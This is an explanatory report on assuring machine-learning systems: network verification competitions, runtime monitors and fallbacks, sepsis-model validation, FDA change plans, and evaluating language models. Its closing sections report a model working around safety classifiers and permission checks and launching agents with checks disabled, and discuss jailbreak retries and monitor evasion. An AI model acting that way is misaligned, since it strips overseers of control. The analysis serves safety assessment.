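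Splitting takes a lot of computation because each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A solver can usually rule out nearly all of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but a fast general way of finding one would also give fast solutions to a large family of hard problems.

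One of these is deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A network can represent such a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. One neuron per clause is enough, plus a few more to reject inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether any input makes the network output "true" is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. A solver that was fast on every network would be fast on every formula too.

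### How far the tools reach now

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on a shared set of problems. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The results below are for the tool that settled the most queries in each group:

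| Task | Network parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Reading traffic signs, with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
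| Sorting large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A quarter of the ACAS Xu queries had counterexamples, so fast solvers are also useful for finding faults. The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's type and the size of the input region, as well as the size of the network. The best tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but none for the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of its size.

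An assessor also has to trust the solver. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof looks like a valid one. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The overall winner had one such case, and another tool had 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had none.

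On one competition set of 200 image queries, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while the competition's overall winner reported 123. The organisers had no counterexamples that contradicted ACT, but the set's designers had removed nearly all the images with easily found counterexamples, so it was a poor test for false proofs. To guard against false proofs in a certificate, a developer could run two independent solvers or use one that writes out its proof for a separate program to check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

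Many solvers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds after each calculation. If a property holds only narrowly, this rounding could make the network on the aircraft violate it, even though the proof is correct for exact numbers. A developer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the system needs.

### Storing every mistake in a table

The ACAS Xu properties are individual safety rules, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in situations they do not cover. But if a table already lists the correct advice, a developer can compare the network's output with every entry.

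Christensen, Stefani and colleagues do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. A "safety net" here is a table of the network's mistakes. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the original table between several small networks, and train each one on every entry in its part.
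2. Run the finished networks on every entry.
3. Store each entry that a network gets wrong, with the correct advice.
4. In flight, look in the stored table first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

Testing a network on its training data would normally exaggerate its accuracy. Here it does not, because the goal is to reproduce a finite list and the test includes the whole list. The results were:

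| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes to store (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
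| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however bad the networks are, though worse networks need a larger table of mistakes. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation more firmly than a statistical bound could, because the error over the whole grid is exactly zero.

They compare the safety nets' memory use with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need, but that table belongs to a much larger system. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets do. More compact storage could shrink the VCAS version to an estimated 20 MiB, a modest saving. The method might save more on the full ACAS Xu, where Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion points for each part of the table. Nobody can tell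 how much without knowing how many of those points the networks would get wrong.

#### Between the grid points

Measurements in flight can fall between grid points, so the system rounds each one to the nearest listed value before it looks up the advice. In HCAS, the listed bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 40,000 feet, that is about 3,100 feet to one side. The original table-based systems instead blend the scores of neighbouring grid points, so they may give different advice in the same situation. The exhaustive check does not show which advice is safer, or whether either is safe.

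An earlier version of the method does cover the values in between. Damour and colleagues (2021), whose work *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes, divided the input space into boxes with table values at their edges. For each box, solvers tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout. If they could not, the developers stored that box's table entries. The two versions differ in what they leave out:

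| | Boxes (2021) | Grid points (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Values between table entries | Covered by the proof | Rounded to the nearest entry |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 seconds only | Eight values up to 60 seconds (HCAS), or every second up to 40 (VCAS) |
| Number of checks | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million (HCAS) and 36.5 million (VCAS) |
| Memory for the networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB (HCAS) and 1.44 MiB (VCAS) |

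Proving a property for a whole box of inputs takes far more work than running the network on a single input, which helps explain why Damour and colleagues checked only one moment of the encounter. A developer who wants a proof that covers the whole encounter would have to prove the property for the boxes at every other moment too.

#### Whether the table is right

Both versions treat the table as the definition of correct advice. If an entry is a turn towards the other aircraft, the combined system will give that advice. The developer needs separate evidence that following the table keeps aircraft apart, for example from simulated encounters or from proofs about how both aircraft move over time.

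That evidence also has to cover the speeds found in real traffic. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, but the standards for the real system allow for speeds up to 600 knots. VCAS covers vertical speeds only up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the standards go up to 10,000. "100% correct" therefore means complete agreement with a simplified table.

### The network that recommends cruise levels

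Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, chose a much less dangerous function for its first attempt at approval. Its Recommended Cruise Level network suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is rated only Level D.

The FAA approved an issue paper for this network that applies to several of the agency's technical standards for equipment. The approval covers a method of compliance, not a finished product. When Bezzecchi and colleagues described the agreement in late 2025, they did not report that the FAA had certified any equipment containing the network.

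Collins has also developed a way to prove limits on a network's error. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, explains that it suits networks that imitate a known function with a few bounded inputs, and demonstrates it on an avionics network, possibly the one for cruise levels. The developer divides the input space into regions and uses a solver to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region. Where the proof fails, the developer obtains more data and divides the region again.

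An invented example shows why dividing helps. Suppose the correct cruise level falls steadily as the aircraft gets heavier, from 38,000 feet at 60 tonnes to 37,000 feet at 62 tonnes. The allowed error is 1,000 feet. The solver's bounds on the network's output are in the third column:

| Weight | Correct level | Network's output | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–62 tonnes | 37,000–38,000 ft | 36,900–38,200 ft | 1,200 ft |
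| 60–61 tonnes | 37,500–38,000 ft | 37,400–38,200 ft | 700 ft |
| 61–62 tonnes | 37,000–37,500 ft | 36,900–37,700 ft | 700 ft |

Over the whole range, the solver must allow for the highest output occurring where the correct level is lowest. Once the developer has calculated the correct level at 61 tonnes, both halves of the range pass. The proof relies on the correct level falling steadily between the calculated points. If it dipped sharply at 60.5 tonnes, the true error could be larger than the table allows.

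The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 100 parts gives ten billion regions, although a developer can leave a larger region undivided if the proof succeeds on it. Cofer argues that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could eventually qualify even for Level A. In many of these cases, a conventional method already exists and the network only saves memory or computing time. The conventional method can then supply the correct answers for the proof.

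### Why cameras and language models are harder

No older method supplies the correct answers for a pedestrian detector. To prove that the detector finds every pedestrian, someone would have to write "this image contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why developers train a network.

Developers therefore prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take one image that people have labelled "pedestrian" and use a solver to prove that the network's classification stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, ε. The proof extends the human label only to these nearly identical images.

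Some of the regions in the competition were tiny. In one set of queries, a camera moved through a room by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of those 100 queries. Another set used a simplified version of YOLO, a popular object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. For 66 of 72 images, the best tool proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the object. A car's camera produces much larger images, and vibration moves it much further than a hundredth of a millimetre.

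A developer can describe larger changes by placing an image generator in front of the network. In another set of queries, a generator drew a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimated the distance. The estimate had to be close to the chosen distance. The leading tools proved this property for eight of the 21 queries and refuted it for 12. The property is much closer to what a driver cares about, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can draw. If the generator draws a vehicle at 30 metres when the chosen distance is 20, a network that correctly estimates 30 will fail.

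Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text has no equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel. The competition's language queries used a separate model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. The developers rephrased a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. Solvers then tried to prove that a small classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. They proved this for 418 queries and refuted it for 662.

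Many points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample is not necessarily a practical failure. A new rephrasing may also fall outside the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

### What local proofs add to a certificate

Some requirements limit how much a small change in input can affect a model's output. Suppose a developer must show that slight sensor noise never moves a network's estimate of an aircraft's position by more than 5 centimetres. A solver can prove this for each test image, which is stronger evidence than trying a thousand random alterations and extrapolating from them.

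Other properties describe how a network's output should change when its input changes. Collins supplied the competition's networks for predicting when an aircraft part will wear out. Engineers may not know exactly how many hours a part has left, but they can require that signs of greater wear never increase the prediction. Other queries about these networks set limits on the effect of noise. Seven tools settled all 62 queries. Each of the 17 refuted queries gave the developers a specific input to investigate.

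For image classifiers, developers usually report the share of test images that the network gets right and for which a solver can prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks whose developers had trained them to be easier to verify:

| Photographs | Largest change to a pixel value, out of 255 | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
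| Ten categories | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 200 categories | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training for provable robustness can greatly reduce a network's ordinary accuracy. The network that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for selective prediction classified 93.5% of similar ten-category photographs correctly. Switching from that network to the one in the first row would provide proofs of robustness to tiny alterations but more than double the number of ordinary mistakes. For a braking camera, that would be a bad trade unless tiny alterations caused most of the dangerous failures.

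The proofs also apply only to the images the developer chose. Suppose the network answers correctly on 3,000 independent pedestrian images from real driving, and the proof succeeds for each one. By the rule of three, this would show only, with 95% confidence, that the network is wrong or lacks such a proof on at most about one in 1,000 new images from the same source.

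## Monitors, fallbacks and evidence from use

Many models will never have a proof, or enough hours of testing, to show that they meet a strict limit on failure rate. An authority may still be able to certify a system that contains such a model. The developer surrounds the model with simpler parts that monitor it and take over when it goes wrong, and concentrates on verifying those parts. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

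### An unverified model inside verified parts

Control engineers proposed the idea in 1998, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, and the standards body ASTM published a standard for it in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), describes five parts:

| Part | What it does | Verified? |
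|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job, for example with a neural network | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other verified parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and decides when to intervene | Yes |
| Recovery function | Serves as the fallback that keeps the aircraft safe | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output of either the complex function or the fallback | Yes |

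The verified parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, also require that wherever the complex function operates, some monitor can detect its misbehaviour and some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Designers have to close any gap with another monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there.

The monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose an aircraft descending at 50 metres per second must stay above 150 metres. If detection and switching take half a second, and the aircraft loses another 100 metres while pulling up, the monitor has to start responding by 275 metres. Designers must also decide when the network gets control back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that some systems return control as soon as the warning condition ends, while others keep the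 fallback active until a separate condition holds. Returning control immediately can make the system switch rapidly between the network and the fallback.

### What a monitor can check

The easiest monitors to verify enforce limits on what the system does. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a monitor ends an unmanned cargo aircraft's flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. The monitor needs only a position and a map, however complicated the autopilot is. Monitors of this kind can't detect when a camera-based system misses a vehicle, so perception systems need other checks.

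A monitor can check whether current conditions lie inside the operational design domain (ODD). This requires a sensor for every condition the ODD specifies. If the ODD excludes visibility below 150 metres, for example, the system has to measure visibility. A monitor can also compare the input with the training data to detect images unlike those it contains, or compare the model's output with a second source. If the model detects nothing in the camera image but the radar detects an object 40 metres ahead, the car could brake. But the radar may be wrong, and braking hard on an empty motorway is also dangerous.

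*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for a normal landing. The input monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The internal monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer when the network's output was correct, and flagged values outside that range.

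The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The last column below follows from the published results:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| Input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the internal monitor did much better than chance on its own. The ODD monitor may still be worth having, because it keeps the network from being used in conditions that nobody has tested, whether or not the network does well there. Dario and colleagues chose simple methods to illustrate their framework, and conclude that the monitors reject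 too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### How often detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

More sophisticated detectors do well on some tests and badly on others. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on a strong image classifier with 1,000 categories. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, so it raised false alarms on the other 5%. Across 11 older test sets, the best detector for each set missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of the unfamiliar images. A developer cannot choose a detector this way without knowing what will turn up in use.

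They then built a harder set from 655 photographs that earlier annotators had wrongly placed in one of the 1,000 categories, such as a small striped fish labelled "electric ray". The best of the 21 detectors missed 65% of these. Among other kinds of model, the lowest miss rate was 51%, from a method that relied on thousands of names for similar objects outside the 1,000 categories, most or all of them written by a language model. The same model missed only 6% when the researchers gave it the correct names for the unfamiliar objects, but a developer can't do this for objects that nobody has thought of.

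False alarms matter as much as misses. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. The car can't brake for each one, so the developer has to require several alarms in a row or accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

An assessor also has to check how a published figure is defined. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", meaning the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for control systems, uses the same name for the share of normal cases that set off an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Under either definition, a detector no better than chance scores about 95%. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial images, the best detector for a task involving almonds scored 93.4% on rye flakes,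 only slightly better than chance.

### Combining the failure rates

Suppose a braking model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the cause of the failure, and the fallback always works, the system fails at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = one in ten million hours.

The fallback can fail too. If it fails one time in 1,000 when the car needs it, the system's rate doubles to about one in five million hours. False alarms can also cause crashes. If the monitor brakes unnecessarily once every ten hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops causes a crash, the monitor causes one crash every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the budget.

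Independence makes the biggest difference. Suppose 5% of the model's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor. The rate is then

1/10,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) ≈ one in 196,000 hours,

or about 51 times worse. Improving the monitor so that it misses only one in a million of the other failures would barely help, because the rate would still be one in 200,000 hours. To stay near one in ten million, the developer has to show that shared causes account for no more than about one failure in 1,000.

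Ordinary driving is a slow way to show this. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 independent model failures without a miss. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the complete system directly against its budget. Runtime assurance therefore reduces testing only if the developer can prove that the monitor works or produce model failures on demand. Cofer describes a flight demonstration in which a neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft, with a monitor and a conventional backup planner. One of the trials used a deliberately defective network to produce failures on demand.

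*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves that its controller always has a safe plan available, provided that the monitor has not missed a perception fault. Evidence that the monitor detects these faults is therefore still needed.

### Looking for shared causes

Engineers can start by listing everything that the model and the monitor have in common, such as a camera, power supply, training images or labels. Different sensors can also share a cause of failure, since dense fog affects both cameras and laser scanners. A human mistake can affect both the model and the monitor too. If the team that wrote the ODD forgot about low sun, the training set and the ODD monitor will probably both omit it.

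The engineers then create each suspected cause and count how many of the resulting failures the monitor misses. Dario and colleagues did this by adding blur, fog, brightness and electronic noise to the runway images. With moderate noise, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the share of errors the internal monitor caught fell from 20% to 6%. The internal monitor uses values from inside the network, so noise that disrupts the network can also disrupt the monitor. The input monitor caught every error in the same test, but only because it rejected every image.

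An average over all failures would hide this, so the developer should report the monitor's miss rate for each cause. Small samples are again a problem, because a monitor that catches all of 60 failures could still have a true miss rate of almost 5%. The developer also can't inject a cause that nobody has thought of, so failures from real use remain important even when the monitor does well on injected ones.

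### When a person can be the fallback

ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. In a machine-learning autopilot that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the pilot is a second backup after an automatic one, and can switch off the autopilot or take the controls. For camera-based systems, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) finds that the usual fallback is a human driver or emergency braking, and that researchers have given too little attention to what should happen after an alarm.

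A person can count as the fallback only if they have time to act. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking will travel about 150 metres in that time. That driver may be an adequate fallback when the car warns early of approaching fog, but not when a lorry is stopped 80 metres ahead.

The person also needs to know that something is wrong. If the monitor misses the failure, the driver gets no alarm and has to notice the lorry while supervising a system that almost always works. A developer who wants to count driver takeover as a safeguard should test it with ordinary drivers, including distracted ones. Even with a perfect monitor, if the model fails once in 10,000 hours and drivers take over successfully nine times in ten, the system still fails once in 100,000 hours. Frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond. The 2017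 edition of the ASTM standard called for manufacturers to minimise them because they undermine users' confidence.

### Releasing in stages and watching for change

Before a model controls anything, a developer can run it silently and record what it would have done while a driver or doctor makes the decisions. The developer can then release it in stages. Suppose a carmaker activates a braking system in 1,000 cars that are each driven an hour a day. Thirty days without a dangerous failure gives 30,000 hours of driving, which supports a claim of at most one such failure per 10,000 hours. Another 30 failure-free days with 10,000 cars supports a limit of about one per 100,000 hours. Supporting a limit of one per ten million hours takes 300 failure-free days with 100,000 cars.

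Deploying a system in stages doesn't reduce the evidence needed, but it limits how many people a bad system can hurt before anyone notices. Each stage also has to include the conditions of the next, because a summer trial, for example, provides no evidence about how the system performs in snow.

Accident reports are rare and arrive late. If 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year and the system just meets a limit of one failure in ten million hours, the carmaker should expect three failures a year. Six failures in a year could mean that the failure rate has doubled, but even at the original rate, six or more would occur by chance in about one year in 12. Records of when the monitor intervened are more plentiful. If the developer assumed one intervention in 10,000 hours and the records show five in the same time, the safety calculation is probably wrong, and the developer can find out before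 a crash. The 2017 ASTM standard treated repeated use of the fallback in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

The inputs can also change, which is called drift. A new camera supplier or a new style of road marking may alter the images without causing an immediate accident. A developer can detect the change by comparing recent images with the test images, but needs new labelled cases to find out whether the model has become worse. *Certified Machine-Learning Models* (Damiani and Ardagna, 2020) proposes certificates that depend on continuing statistical tests of a black-box model in use. Such tests could work for error rates of a few percent, where a few thousand cases are informative, but not for one failure in ten million hours.

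### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform poorly in a new place from the first day. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that warned staff when patients were at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula but proprietary, so outsiders had to judge it by its outputs.

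Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia networks, where guessing gives 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* states that Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The review pooled three outside studies, with over 900,000 cases, and found 0.65. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reported that the model had missed two-thirds of the Michigan patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

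Part of the gap came from how sepsis cases were identified. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate while giving them little new information.

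In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. This time the results broadly agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

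The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with suitable thresholds, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

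The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic does not consider the model's early scores reliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60% to 42%.

Unlike in a laboratory test, a model in use can affect the records used to evaluate it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert could help to create the record that makes it look correct. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

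### Retraining and the FDA's change plans

A retrained model needs new tests, even if it does better on average, because it may fail on cases that the old version handled. The monitor may need new tests too. Dario and colleagues' internal monitor depends on the values one network produces, so the developer would have to rebuild it for a new network.

Nagarajan and colleagues list easier upgrades as an advantage of runtime assurance, since a developer could replace the complex function after certification with few changes to the certified parts. This is reasonable for the cargo aircraft's boundary, which the monitor enforces whatever the autopilot does. It is less convincing for the braking system. If the new model fails ten times as often, the whole system fails ten times as often, even if the monitor's miss rate stays the same. That rate may also no longer apply if the new model fails in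 different ways.

American medical regulation lets a manufacturer settle some of these questions in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for a plan with three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data, the retraining method, the pass criteria and the procedure for updating devices.
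3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests address those risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. For example, a plan for a skin-cancer model might let the manufacturer retrain the model each year on new images, but require each new version to detect at least 90% of melanomas in images from clinics that supplied no training data. If a version detects 89%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would be a deviation, which generally makes it illegal to sell the device. A significant change outside the plan, such as adding a new disease, would probably need a new application.

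If the pass criteria only required each version to come within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could lower detection from 90% to 80% without violating the plan. A fixed minimum detection rate prevents this. The FDA has a related safeguard for manufacturers seeking clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan.

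## General-purpose models, whose inputs cannot be listed

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients because it knows what goes in (a set of measurements) and what comes out (a score). A language model accepts any text and writes text in reply. Developers can also give it tools, making it an agent that can search the web, edit files and run programs, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Such a model has no agreed operational design domain (ODD), and it is hard to see what the table of conditions would contain.

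Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the rest or sort them into groups in which every message is about equally likely to make the model fail.

A company that builds a narrower product on a general-purpose model can sometimes define an operational design domain (ODD) for it. If a hospital uses a language model only to give each doctor's note one of 40 billing codes, the hospital can list the departments and types of note involved, and count the wrong codes. A developer who releases the model to the public can't list its inputs this way.

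### Disputed failures and deliberate ones

Assessors of a braking camera agree that hitting a stopped lorry is a failure, even if they disagree about how many failures are acceptable. With a language model, the same answer can be a failure for one user and good service for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, the version for everyone, has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos answers more of these requests for vetted users. Anthropic accepts that Fable's safeguards will also block some harmless requests, which is an error too, though usually a less serious one.

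Agents can also fail in ways that are not visible in any single step. OpenAI recommends asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. It also recommends that tests match real use in the mix and length of tasks. A test of 20-step tasks is weak evidence about an agent that will work for 2,000 steps.

Some users look for failures on purpose, and a person who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request. Rain, by contrast, occurs regardless of a camera's weaknesses, so a developer can weight rainy conditions by how often they occur. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Anthropic's model of November 2025 scored 99.78% on a test of harmful requests, so it handled 0.22% badly. If every attempt had an independent 0.22% chance of success, a user would have a 50% chance of succeeding within 315 attempts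 and an 89% chance within 1,000. But real attempts aren't independent, because the model may refuse one request every time, and a wording that works once may work for everyone who copies it.

### What remains of the earlier methods

Most of the methods for cameras and aircraft still apply, but they support narrower claims:

| Method | What it can still show for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
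| Coverage of conditions | Tests reached every category on a list of hazards, which may be incomplete |
| Statistical testing | A failure rate for one collection of prompts or tasks |
| Proof | Properties of small components, or of ordinary software around the model |
| Data and process records | Which version the developer tested, and how; the training text is too large for people to read |
| Monitors | A check on requests, answers and actions, with a miss rate that attackers try to raise |
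| Experience in use | Failures that someone noticed, under users' current habits |

Limits on an agent's actions are the safeguard least affected when its inputs cannot be listed. If ordinary software prevents an agent from sending email outside the company, that rule holds whatever text the agent reads, much as a boundary monitor can end a cargo aircraft's flight regardless of how its autopilot works. Engineers can test such a rule by conventional methods. But they can't write a similar rule against bad medical advice, because the monitor would have to recognise bad advice. Developers use other learned models to do that, and those models also need evidence that they work.

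### What developers report

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, agents and behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Some results come from fixed sets of harmful requests, and others from red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the testers find none, it is hard to estimate how often the model would fail, because they did not sample attacks at random.

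Capability tests support a different argument, that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic can no longer make this argument for known weapons and needs safeguards instead. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, a judgement that still rests on what the model failed to do in tests.

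Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm stop working as models improve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well as at release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing Astra therefore depended on its safeguards.

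A test can also become too easy to show how risky a model is. On a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were near the top of its scale, and because the targets were simulated people. That description is fair, but the test still gives an assessor no evidence that the risk is low.

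Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not extend capabilities beyond those of the company's strongest model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relies on an assessment of another model, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged very low. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. When the judgement about a reference model changes, an assessor has to reopen every case that relied on it.

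### What a rate below 0.01% bounds

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

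The card's summary gives this rate without the number of completions, which an assessor needs to calculate an upper confidence bound. With 20,000 completions, "fewer than 0.01%" would mean at most one case, and the 95% upper bound would be about 0.024%. With a million, it would mean at most 99 cases and a bound of about 0.012%. Both bounds are valid only if the completions are independent and resemble future use.

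An agent may need many completions for one task. If a task takes 200, a rate of 0.01% per completion allows such behaviour in up to 2% of tasks, or 20 tasks a day for a company that runs 1,000. The share would be lower if several cases occurred in the same task.

The percentage also includes only the cases that the monitoring caught. If the monitoring caught half of all cases, the true rate could be twice as high. Anthropic's employees also use the model differently from the public, so the result does not show how the model behaves on unfamiliar tasks or with users who encourage it to ignore restrictions.

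### Covering a list of hazards

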